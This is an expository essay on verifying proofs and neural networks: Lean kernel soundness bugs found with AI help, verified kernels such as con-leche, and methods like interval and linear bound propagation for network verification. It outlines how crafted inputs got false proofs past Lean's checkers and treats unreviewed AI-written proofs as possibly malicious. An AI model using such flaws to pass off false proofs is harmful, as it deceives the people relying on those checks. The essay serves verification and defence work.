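Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used AI to search the kernel for more bugs. The first round led to six fixes, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) sorts by severity. Some were not for soundness bugs. One of the soundness bugs could get past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, unless the user also ran an external checker. Nanoda caught all the mistakes from this round.

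A later round found three more routes to a proof of False, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes:

| Fault | Where it was | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about equality depended on earlier questions | official kernel | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| A failed test for being a proposition counted as "no" | official kernel | nanoda accepted the bogus proof too; lean4lean probably didn't have the bug |
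| A counter overflowed | Lean's runtime, which manages memory | kernels built without this runtime were unaffected |

The equality fault arose from the way the kernel stored results. Its equality test sometimes fails for expressions that are equal, so it might confirm a=b and b=c but not a=c. Once the kernel had confirmed a=b and b=c, however, it stored all three expressions in one group and accepted a=c. Each acceptance followed from correct results, but the change from rejecting an equality to accepting it was enough for an exploit.

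The test for propositions matters because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. "There is a number" has one proof that uses 0 and another that uses 1. If one could extract the number from a proof, these equal proofs would have to give equal numbers, so 0 would equal 1. The kernel has a check to prevent this extraction, but it skipped the check when it failed to determine whether something was a proposition.

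The overflowing counter is the same kind of bug as the one in the first section's checker, which stored block lengths in one byte. Lean's runtime counted the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the count wrap around, so that the runtime freed memory the kernel was still using.

All three routes require someone to construct an input on purpose. Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

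### Was the logic at fault?

These bugs were all in the program, not in Lean's type theory. The typing rules require every argument to have the right type, but the program skipped a check. The fix was to restore the check, with no change to the rules.

A fault in the logic would be much worse than a fault in a checker's code. The classic example is Frege's added axiom, which let anyone who followed the rules correctly derive a contradiction. Every faithful checker would accept that derivation, so running ten kernels would be no better than running one. Rechecking can find faults in the code, but we need a soundness proof to rule out a fault in the logic.

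A single theorem of the form "whatever this program accepts is true in a model" rules out both kinds of fault.

### Giving every expression a set

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a proof that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. An environment consists of all the definitions, axioms and theorems that a development has built up. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the program and its proof under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

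The construction follows an earlier model by Carneiro. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the basic idea while discussing a prototype. The meaning of each expression e is a set [e]. If the checker concludes that e has type t, the proof must show that [e] is a member of [t]. If it concludes that e and e′ are equal, the proof must show that [e] = [e′].

For functions between ordinary types, the meanings are what one would expect:

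- [A→B] is the set of functions from [A] to [B].
- [f a] is the value of the function [f] at [a].
- [fun x => b], where x has type A, is the function that sends each member s of [A] to the meaning of b when x stands for s.

Propositions get simpler meanings because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. A true proposition denotes a set with one member, and a false one denotes the empty set.

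The application rule lets the checker conclude f a : B once it has found that f has type A→B and a has type A. By the induction hypothesis, [f] is a function from [A] to [B], and [a] is a member of [A]. So the value of [f] at [a] is a member of [B], as the conclusion requires. For instance, if f is the doubling function and a is 3, the value is 6, which is a member of ℕ.

To prove the computation rule correct, we show that its two sides denote the same set. The left side, (fun x => b) a, denotes the value of b when x stands for [a]. The right side, b with a written in place of x, denotes the same value. For example, (fun x => x+1) 3 and 3+1 both denote 4.

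Once every kind of step has such an argument, consistency follows. If con-leche accepted an expression p as a proof of False, [p] would be a member of [False], which is impossible because [False] is the empty set.

### Why "rule inversion" is hard

The argument for the computation rule assumed that [a] is in the function's domain, and it fails without this assumption. For example, the function that adds 1 to the members of {0, 1, 2} is not defined at 7, so applying it to 7 requires a convention. A common one is that a function's value outside its domain is the empty set, which is also how set theorists usually define 0. The application then has the value 0, but substituting 7 for x in x+1 gives 8.

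The checker must therefore have established that a has the right type before it computes. At that point it may have established only that the whole application (fun x => b) a denotes a member of some set, which doesn't guarantee that a has the right type. In our example the application denotes 0, a member of ℕ, even though 7 is outside the domain.

Type theorists would normally fill this gap by rule inversion, reasoning backwards from a conclusion to the premises it must have come from. If f a has a type, the application rule must have been used somewhere, so f has some type A′→B′ and a has type A′. But the conversion rule can replace types with equal ones, so f may have been given the type A→B although the checker has used it with the type A′→B′. We therefore need to know that if A→B and A′→B′ are equal, then A and A′ are equal too.

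That is hard to prove for Lean, even though it seems obvious. Carneiro published a proof in 2019, but *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports an error in it. The proof sorted derivations into numbered levels. It needed the result of substituting an expression from level j into one from level i to be at level max(i, j), but only level i+j is certain. With levels 2 and 3, the result might be at level 5 when the proof needs 3. Carneiro downgraded the theorem to a conjecture. His proof that Lean's theory is sound still holds, because one can build the set-theoretic model without the conjecture, but a proof that a type checker is correct still needs it in some form.

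Breitner's prototype avoided the problem by working out the types of the function's body and its argument again before each such computation. It also constructed a proof in set theory for every step. Both made it too slow to be practical, and Breitner abandoned it. Con-leche has a single proof that covers all its runs, so it doesn't need to construct proofs in set theory as it runs. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, executing 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

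Carneiro plans a longer proof for lean4lean, based on the type theory: he will formalise the typing rules, prove them sound, and prove that the program follows them. In July this work didn't yet cover inductive types, and lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied the kernel's code for inductive types. De Moura notes that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the proof to be finished within a few months, and in December Breitner reported rumours that an AI had completed the theoretical part, though nobody had published it. The finished proof will be useful even though con-leche exists, because lean4lean follows the official kernel's design very closely.

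### What still has to be trusted

Con-leche's theorem leaves several things in the trusted base:

- **The set theory.** The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, some such assumption is unavoidable.
- **The official kernel.** It checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug there could have let a faulty proof through.
- **The compiler and runtime.** The theorem is about con-leche's source code. The program that actually runs also depends on Lean's compiler, memory management and arithmetic for large numbers.

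(Somebody also has to read the theorem's formal statement, as with any other theorem.)

The risk in using the official kernel to check the proof that its replacement is correct seems small, even though it looks circular. The bugs of July and August needed carefully constructed inputs, so an honest mistake in the proof would have been unlikely to trigger one. Con-leche's proof is also an ordinary Lean proof, so anyone who distrusts the official kernel can recheck it with nanoda.

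The compiler and runtime are a more serious worry, because August's overflowing counter was in the runtime. A proof about con-leche's source code would not have ruled out that bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Compiler or runtime bugs could let a false proof past both checkers only if Lean and Rust had matching bugs, which is very unlikely.

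Con-ron shares con-leche's algorithm and consistency proof, so any mistake in that proof would affect both. It also requires trusting Aeneas's account of what Rust programs do. Nanoda shares neither their code nor their proof, which is a reason to keep using it even though it has no proof of its own.

### How much set theory does Lean need?

Mathematicians used to set theory may wonder what they are accepting when they accept a Lean proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, points them to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner translates ZFC into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and translates a version of that type theory back into ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it already satisfy the axioms of ZFC. The second translation needs these cardinals because each of Lean's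 levels Type, Type 1, Type 2 and so on must contain all the functions between its own members. Carneiro (2019) did the same for Lean's own type theory. Together these results show that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is.

Two theories can prove different statements about arithmetic even if each is consistent whenever the other is. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but the enlarged theory proves a false statement about numbers. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers are provable in Lean and in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Someone who accepts that set theory therefore need not worry that Lean's unfamiliar foundations lead to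 extra theorems of this kind.

For the Riemann hypothesis, consistency alone is enough to guarantee that a correct Lean proof has a true conclusion. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain inequality about the divisors of n holds for every positive whole number n. If the hypothesis were false, the inequality would fail for some n, and Lean could prove this by a finite calculation. A correct Lean proof of the hypothesis could then exist only if Lean's calculus were inconsistent.

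### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, draws a different lesson from the Collatz episode. He argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Bugs in Lean and Rocq have come from features such as nested types and recursive functions, which both systems build into the kernel. In set theory or simple type theory, one can construct these features from a few axioms. The construction is tedious, but the kernel checks it like any other mathematics, so a mistake in it can't produce a contradiction.

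Paulson also thinks storing proofs is unnecessary. In a design that Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the kernel's rules can create its values. A program that holds a theorem must have derived it, so it can discard the steps. Paulson compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed.

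That last point was out of date two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every mistake from the first round of Selsam's search, including soundness bugs in the official kernel. But people had gone looking for those bugs, so Paulson could still say that none of this had saved a mathematician from a false theorem.

The argument for smaller kernels seems right to me as far as soundness is concerned, and Breitner's work partly bears it out.

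His tool lean-inductive-models builds any inductive type that Lean allows out of five basic ones, and proves the computation rules as ordinary theorems. It also caught both exploits of the equality fault. Paulson recommends HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, but ranks Candle, a version of HOL Light with a correctness proof, above both.

But discarding the proofs means that nobody can run them through a checker that someone else wrote. People wanted to do this in November 2026.

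### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

con-leche was only weeks old when Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Sutherland reported the same day that con-leche had accepted the full exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported the next day that con-ron had accepted it too.

An AI had written the proof, Claude had written con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so it is reassuring that nanoda also accepted the proof.

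One critic objected that a kernel checks only how a proof is put together, not whether the argument holds. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that for a formal proof these are the same thing. Suppose a proof goes through an intermediate claim P that is trivially true. Then the step from P to the conclusion has to prove the conclusion without any help from P, and the kernel checks that step too.

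Anyone who receives a Lean proof can make the same checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Compile it.** All 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof compiled without errors. This catches ordinary mistakes, but it isn't enough for a proof from an untrusted source.
2. **List the axioms.** The command `#print axioms` shows what a theorem depends on. Normally this should be at most Lean's three standard axioms. An unfinished proof shows up here as an extra axiom.
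3. **Recheck it with several kernels.** Export the proof and run up-to-date versions of kernels that different people wrote. Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on the Riemann proof.

A bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why the axiom list matters. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. Under Lean's logical definition, a slice from an extremely distant position is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, and Lean's editor marked the proof as finished. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on trusting the compiled code, and the axiom list showed that trust as a fourth axiom.

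The Collatz disproof would have survived the first two checks. A current version of nanoda would have rejected it at the third.

How far down the list to go depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends checking malicious proofs with comparator, which also checks that the theorem proved is the one the user asked for. Since version 4.35.0, `lake check --paranoid` runs the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron on a whole project. De Moura warns that the current method of exporting proofs won't scale to the largest developments, one of which already has more than 50 million lines.

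## What a trained network lacks that a calculus has

The proof about con-leche gives every expression a set as its meaning and shows that each step of the checker agrees with those meanings. A similar proof for a neural network would give meanings to the numbers inside it and show that each layer preserves them. This works when the meanings are just numbers, but it usually fails when they are concepts like "pedestrian".

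### Rules that preserve truth

In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) compares a formal system to a game played with tokens. He explains that soundness matters so much for computers because a machine running a sound system only has to follow the rules of the game, and "the semantics will take care of itself".

An example from the Open University's *4.1.4 Interpreted automatic formal systems*, based on Haugeland's, shows how much depends on the interpretation. The tokens are the letters a to n, and each move adds letters to the end of a string:

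| Start | Letters added | Under one key | Under another key |
|---|---|---|---|
| aka | ce | 7+7, 14 | 0+0, 24 |
| cgmami | egj | 12×7×5, 420 | 26×0×8, 469 |

More than 87 billion possible keys match the fourteen letters with ten digits and four arithmetic signs. The moves are the same under every key, but the results are true under hardly any of them. The rules work under the first key because somebody designed them for it.

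Haugeland considered logic and mathematics a narrow special case. A reply in a conversation has to be relevant and sensible as well as true, and he knew of no satisfactory account of what "making sense" is. He suggested, not very seriously, that the rules might have to preserve "nonasininity". He noted that a chess program can follow its rules perfectly and still lose, because the rules are only rules of thumb for winning.

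### Where the induction stops

A network's arithmetic does have an exact semantics. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) treats each layer as a function from one vector, or list of numbers, to another, so the network denotes the composition of these functions. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses the same semantics to translate a network into logic, with a variable and an equation for each unit. It shows by induction over the layers that the equations hold for a given input exactly when every variable has the value its unit computes.

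This is a soundness proof of a kind, but the property it carries from layer to layer is only "this variable has the right value". Two small networks from Bollig's notes show what is missing. Both have inputs x and y and three ReLU units. Somebody designed the first one:

ReLU(x−y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

The first unit's value is x − y if x is larger than y, and 0 otherwise. The other two terms together give y. So the output is the larger of x and y. Each of these statements is about x and y, and the third follows from the first two, as in a derivation.

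The second network has less convenient weights:

0.24×ReLU(0.33x+0.2y) + 0.84×ReLU(1.13y−0.1x) + 0.97×ReLU(1.03x−1.03y) + 0.07

| x | y | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.96 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 9 | 9.77 | 9.03 |
| 4 | 93 | 104.69 | 92.79 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 103.14 |

Bollig gives the first three outputs and remarks that it is less clear what this network computes. Those outputs suggest the maximum again, with the second unit holding roughly y, but in the fourth row y is 5 and the unit holds 0. The arithmetic is correct in every row. Our guess about what the unit stands for was wrong, and no designer had ever decided what it should stand for.

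To prove in this style that a network recognises pedestrians, we would need a relation between each layer's values and the scene in front of the camera. For the input layer, the relation is that the values are the pixels of a photograph of the scene, and for the last layer, that the label is true of the scene. We would also have to find relations for the layers in between and prove that each layer leads from one relation to the next. The designer of a calculus starts with such a relation, but training doesn't supply one.

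We can easily get a relation that every layer preserves by choosing "the remaining layers turn these values into the right label", which resembles Clarke's choice of loop invariant. But showing that this relation holds for the input means showing that the network labels the photograph correctly, which is what we wanted to prove. Clarke's choice was useful because he only had to show that an invariant exists, whereas we need one that we can check.

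People can also look for patterns in a network's internal values after training. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that extracts rules from a collision-avoidance network, such as which values after the third layer lead to the advice "weak left". These rules relate the internal values to the network's output, but not to the aircraft outside.

So we have three separate questions about a trained network:

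- Does the machine compute the function that the weights define? Rounding can make the results differ.
- Does that function have a stated property?
- Do the values inside the network stand for what we take them to stand for?

We can sometimes prove an answer to the second question even if we know nothing about the third. Bollig's second network, for example, always outputs at least 0.07, because none of the three ReLU terms can be negative. This proves that the network doesn't compute the maximum, since the larger of two negative numbers is negative.

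### Properties that people can write down

The standard examples of writable properties concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the system's development had relied on a large lookup table, which researchers then replaced with 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network's inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

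Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" doesn't get the lowest score. *SpecRepair* (2021) lists the numbers behind these words:

| Words | Numbers |
|---|---|
| directly ahead | distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, at most 0.06 radians (about 3°) to either side |
| moving towards the aircraft | heading differs by at least 3.10 radians (about 178°), speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second |
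| "clear of conflict" doesn't get the lowest score | its score is greater than the smallest of the other four |

Someone had to choose these numbers, and they cover fewer cases than the verbal description does. For example, the property does not cover an intruder 1,900 feet straight ahead.

The words used to describe a property can also be wrong. In Property 3, the phrase "directly ahead" leaves out the height. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that two of the networks, N1,7 and N1,8, violate this property, but *SpecRepair* lists these two and N1,9 as exempt from it. These three networks handle the encounters in which the two aircraft will stay at different heights for longest, so "clear of conflict" may well be good advice.

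Property 2 requires only that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five options, when the intruder is distant and much slower. A network could satisfy this and still advise an unnecessary sharp turn. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) adds a stronger version that requires "clear of conflict" to get the lowest score.

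ACAS Xu is an easy case because its inputs are quantities that people already have words and units for, and because its networks have a written reference to match. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that the original system computes its scores from an explicit mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. Verifiers now handle these properties routinely. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a property and a network.

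Monotonicity can also be stated formally, for example that a higher income never lowers a credit score. So can a simple kind of fairness, that two applicants who differ only in their sex get the same result.

For images, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the label stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given one. The label can still be wrong. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness a on the left and b on the right, and the label should be "left" when the left pixel is brighter. A badly trained network computes a−0.5b and outputs "left" when the result is positive. For a=0.6 and b=0.8 the result is 0.2, so the network outputs "left" although the right pixel is brighter.

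If we change each pixel by up to 0.05, the result changes by at most 0.075 and stays positive. The network is therefore locally robust around this image, yet its answer is wrong for every image in the region. Some versions of the property also require the network's label to match the one in the dataset, but the wrong answer still passes if the person who labelled the image also wrote "left".

A perfect classifier can't be robust everywhere either. The images (0.50, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.50) are very close, and they need different labels.

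Nobody has written down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Bollig remarks that if we could write down what distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. This seems right for photographs but slightly too strong in general, since the ACAS Xu networks replaced an existing table, and a definition can be easy to state but slow to compute.

Honesty seems even harder to define than what a photograph shows. People can label photographs, which gives us examples of the right answer. They can also label a system's statements as true or false, but those labels don't establish whether the system is honest, because an honest speaker may be mistaken and a liar may happen to tell the truth. To define honesty, we would have to say which of the network's internal values count as beliefs, which again requires knowing what those values mean.

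### The embedding gap

Even a writable property has to get from the language of the problem into the language of the network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, give an example in which a network steers a car along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. At each step the network receives the current and previous sensor readings, x and y, of the car's distance from the centre line. It outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network has to satisfy:

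if x and y are between −3.25 and 3.25, then c+2x−y is between −1.25 and 1.25 (exclusive).

To see why this keeps the car on the road, let p be the car's previous position and q its current one. The car moved by q−p in the last step and will move by q−p+c plus the change in the wind in the next, so its next position will be 2q−p+c plus the change in the wind. If the sensor were exact, 2q−p+c would equal c+2x−y, whose absolute value is below 1.25. The sensor errors add at most 2×0.25+0.25=0.75, and the change in the wind adds at most 1. The total is less than 3, so the car is still on the road, and by induction it never leaves.

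This induction succeeds where the one over layers failed because it runs over time steps, and the designers defined the numbers at every step as positions of a car. The proof treats the network as a single step with one proved property, so nobody needs to know what its hidden units mean.

But this network doesn't receive its inputs in metres. The program first converts each reading x to (x+4)/8, so that it lies between 0 and 1. If a and b are the converted readings, the verifier has to prove:

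if a and b are between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then c+16a−8b−4 is between −1.25 and 1.25 (exclusive).

It is the same property, but an expert on cars would struggle to recognise it. If somebody made a mistake in the conversion, the verifier could prove the wrong statement with no sign of the error.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this problem the embedding gap. They divide the proof about the whole system into three parts:

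1. The network has a property stated in terms of vectors.
2. Any network with that property, together with the conversions before and after it, has a property stated in terms of the problem.
3. Any component with that second property makes the whole system safe.

Verifiers for networks can do part 1 and proof assistants are good at part 3, but neither is well suited to part 2. Daggitt and colleagues' tool, Vehicle, lets users write the property once, in metres, and generates the other versions from it. For a car, this removes the slips, but it can't help when nobody can state the property in terms of the problem.

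The gap is wider when the inputs aren't naturally numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues consider an answer of Yes or No, coded as 0 or 1. To save time, people usually have the verifier cover the whole range from 0 to 1, including meaningless values such as 0.97. This is a safe over-approximation, but it can cause false alarms.

With language, a correct proof can guarantee a wrong classification. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that has to recognise when users ask whether it is human. A program turns each sentence into a vector, and a verifier proves that the network gives the same classification throughout a region around one such question. Most points in the region don't correspond to any sentence, but the region may contain the vector of a sentence that means something else. When a language model rephrased a question of this kind, one result was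 "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence's vector is in the region, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

### Defining a concept with a second network

Xie and colleagues propose a way around the missing definitions. To specify that a car brakes for stop signs, they would train a second network, g, to detect stop signs, and require that for every image where g outputs "yes", the driving network f outputs "decelerate". This requirement refers only to the arithmetic of the two networks, so a verifier can check it.

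This was tested on small networks that classify traffic signs and handwritten digits, with the requirement that f output a given class whenever g detected it. All the traffic-sign networks passed. For the digits, the verifier timed out once and found a counterexample in every other case.

The traffic-sign result is surprising because the property covers every possible image, including random noise, and separately trained networks seldom agree on noise. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of 16×16 pixels explains it. Alternatively, some of the second networks may never output "yes", which would make the property trivially true, like the statement about even primes greater than 2.

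Such a proof relies on what g classifies as a stop sign. If g misses signs that are partly covered in snow, f may drive past them and still satisfy the specification. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply such networks. Different data makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

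The proof is still useful if we have independent evidence about g. Suppose tests show that g misses one stop sign in 1,000. Since f brakes for every sign that g detects, f fails to brake for at most one in 1,000 under the same conditions. The proof lets us test g instead of f, which helps if g is easier to test. But the evidence about g is statistical, so we can draw only a statistical conclusion about whether f brakes for stop signs.

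A second network can also describe which inputs are realistic. Xie and colleagues used one trained to reproduce its input, assuming it would reproduce unusual images badly. When they allowed only inputs that this network reproduces well, the counterexamples they show for digits were more meaningful than those found without the restriction, which were often random noise. In a similar benchmark in the 2026 competition, a network that generates images defines the variations that a classifier must handle. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to state properties in terms of concepts. Its proofs succeeded only for small regions of inputs.

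### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people argue that the project is hopeless because of a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem is that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose that a program Q has the property and that a program that never halts lacks it. (In the opposite case, the same argument works with the roles swapped.) Given any program M and input w, we can build a new program that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then does whatever Q does. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same thing as Q, so it has the property. If M doesn't halt on w, neither does the new program, so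 it lacks the property. A program that could always detect the property could therefore tell whether M halts on w, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. The paper assumes a "judge" function that can tell whether any single output is acceptable. Even with this function, no program can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs will be acceptable.

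Like the theorem about faithful translation into Lean, this rules out only a method that handles every case. People have proved many properties of particular programs, including CompCert and seL4. A feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers, always halts. If its input has L bits, one can in principle check a property by trying all 2^L inputs, as Melo and colleagues point out. Even a small greyscale image of 28×28 pixels has 6,272 bits, so this would take far too long in practice, but the question is still decidable. Bollig's notes also show that a large class of properties is decidable for feed-forward ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, while some questions about recurrent networks, which can process inputs of any length, are undecidable.

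A proof about a finite computer can be far shorter than a list of its states. We proved in one line that Bollig's second network never outputs less than 0.07, although it has infinitely many possible inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest that verifying even a finite computer would require a much larger one, which is true of a method that tries every state.

They conclude that developers should build AI systems to be provable instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones afterwards. Developers would start with components that have a proved property and combine them using operations that preserve it, much like the axioms and rules of a calculus. For example, a finite series of layers that each halt also halts. A language model that runs in a loop may not halt, so they propose limiting the number of steps.

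Acceptable behaviour doesn't combine so easily. A component that gives accurate directions to any address and one that looks up where people live may each be acceptable, but together they could help a stalker, so the judge would have to examine the combined system's output. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that does this and substitutes a harmless output whenever the judge rejects the original. The filtered system is provably acceptable to the judge, provided the judge always halts. They recognise that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

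## How to prove a property of a trained network

Each ACAS Xu property specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. Proving such a property means showing that the region contains no counterexample. Running the network on every input would take far too long, so a verifier, a program that tries to prove a specification of a given network, calculates with whole sets of inputs.

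Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁+x₂) + ReLU(x₁−x₂).

We want to prove that y is at most 2.5 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both between −1 and 1. The network is the first half of an example in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the verifier DeepPoly. I'll write a for x₁+x₂ and b for x₁−x₂.

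Most verifiers first search briefly for a counterexample, because finding one disproves the property. They start from some input in the region and adjust it step by step to move the output toward a violation, much as training adjusts weights. Here the corners of the region give y=2 when x₁=1 and y=0 when x₁=−1. No search will find an output above 2, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

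### Interval propagation

The simplest proof method gives each value in the network an interval:

1. x₁ and x₂ are in [−1, 1], so a and b are in [−2, 2].
2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so both hidden units are in [0, 2].
3. Their sum y is in [0, 4].

Each step is an over-approximation. For a weighted sum, if x is between l and u, then cx is between cl and cu, with the two ends swapped when c is negative. Adding these inequalities bounds the whole sum. For ReLU, a larger input never gives a smaller output, so if z is between l and u, ReLU(z) is between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

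Sound steps can be chained, as in the analysis of programs. For any input in the region, if the values in one layer lie in their intervals, so do the values in the next. By induction over the layers, the output lies in its interval too. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) states this as a soundness theorem for interval analysis. The induction works because the middle layers only have to preserve the property that each value lies in its interval. It failed for "pedestrian" because nobody could say what those layers should preserve.

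So y is at most 4, which is true but doesn't prove the claim. For y to reach 4, both hidden units would have to be 2, which needs x₂=1 for one and x₂=−1 for the other. The intervals don't record that the two units share their inputs.

### Linear bounds

A verifier can keep track of shared inputs by storing formulas as well as numbers. The formulas for a and b are exact, but ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier encloses its graph between straight lines.

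Suppose a unit's input z is between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The line above the graph joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z−l)/(u−l)

If z is negative or zero, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0 because z≥l. If z is positive, the left side is z, and the right side minus z is (−l)(u−z)/(u−l), which is at least 0 because z≤u. So the inequality holds throughout the interval.

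The line below the graph can be cz for any slope c from 0 to 1. ReLU(z) ≥ cz holds for all these slopes, since cz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

In the example l=−2 and u=2, so ReLU(a) ≤ a/2+1 and ReLU(b) ≤ b/2+1. Adding these gives

y ≤ (a+b)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the bound drops from 4 to 3, which is still too weak. At x₁=x₂=1 we have b=0, and the upper line allows the second unit to be 1 when it is really 0.

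This method is also sound, because every inequality holds for every input in the region, and so does whatever follows from them by adding and substituting. The only place where it is easy to go wrong is a negative weight. An upper bound on ReLU(a)−ReLU(b) needs the upper line for the first unit but the lower line for the second. If the lower line has slope c=0, the bound is a/2+1, which is at most 2, the true maximum of the difference. With c=1, the bound is a/2+1−b, which can be as large as 3.

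Both bounds are sound, so the verifier can choose its slopes by any method, and a bad choice reduces only precision. DeepPoly uses c=0 or c=1, whichever leaves less area between the lines. It never keeps both lower lines for a unit, because the number of constraints could then grow very quickly in later layers. α-CROWN, a method used by the verifier that won the 2026 competition, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent.

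To prove that a network classifies correctly, a verifier should bound the difference between the right label's score and each of the others, not the scores themselves. The full network of Singh and colleagues outputs two scores, y+k+1 and k, where k is another hidden unit, and the claim is that the first score is always higher. DeepPoly's separate bounds on the scores are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap, so they don't prove the claim. But the difference between the scores is y+1, which is at least 1, so the first score is always higher.

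### Splitting into cases

A hidden unit causes trouble only if its input can have either sign. If l≥0, ReLU(z) is just z, and if u≤0 it is just 0. Such units are called stable, and no precision is lost on them. We can make an unstable unit stable by treating the two signs of its input as separate cases:

| Case | y equals | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|
| a≥0, b≥0 | a+b = 2x₁ | 2 |
| a≥0, b≤0 | a = x₁+x₂ | 2 |
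| a≤0, b≥0 | b = x₁−x₂ | 2 |
| a≤0, b≤0 | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls under at least one case, so y is at most 2 throughout the region. This proves the claim, and no smaller bound is possible because y is 2 at x₁=x₂=1.

With n unstable units there can be 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers avoid splitting where they can. Branch and bound computes a bound first and splits only if the bound is too weak. Suppose that it splits on the sign of a:

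- If a≤0, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 2. This case is finished, whatever the sign of b.
- If a≥0, then y ≤ a+b/2+1, which can still be as large as 3. So the verifier splits this case on the sign of b, and both halves give 2.

That leaves three cases instead of four. In a network with thousands of units, a good bound can eliminate an enormous number of cases at once.

Branch and bound on the signs is complete for ReLU networks, which means that it proves every true property given enough time. Once every unit in a case is stable, the network is linear in that case, and linear inequalities describe the case's inputs. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear formula under linear constraints, then finds the exact maximum. These results apply to the real-number model, which is the network as a function in exact arithmetic.

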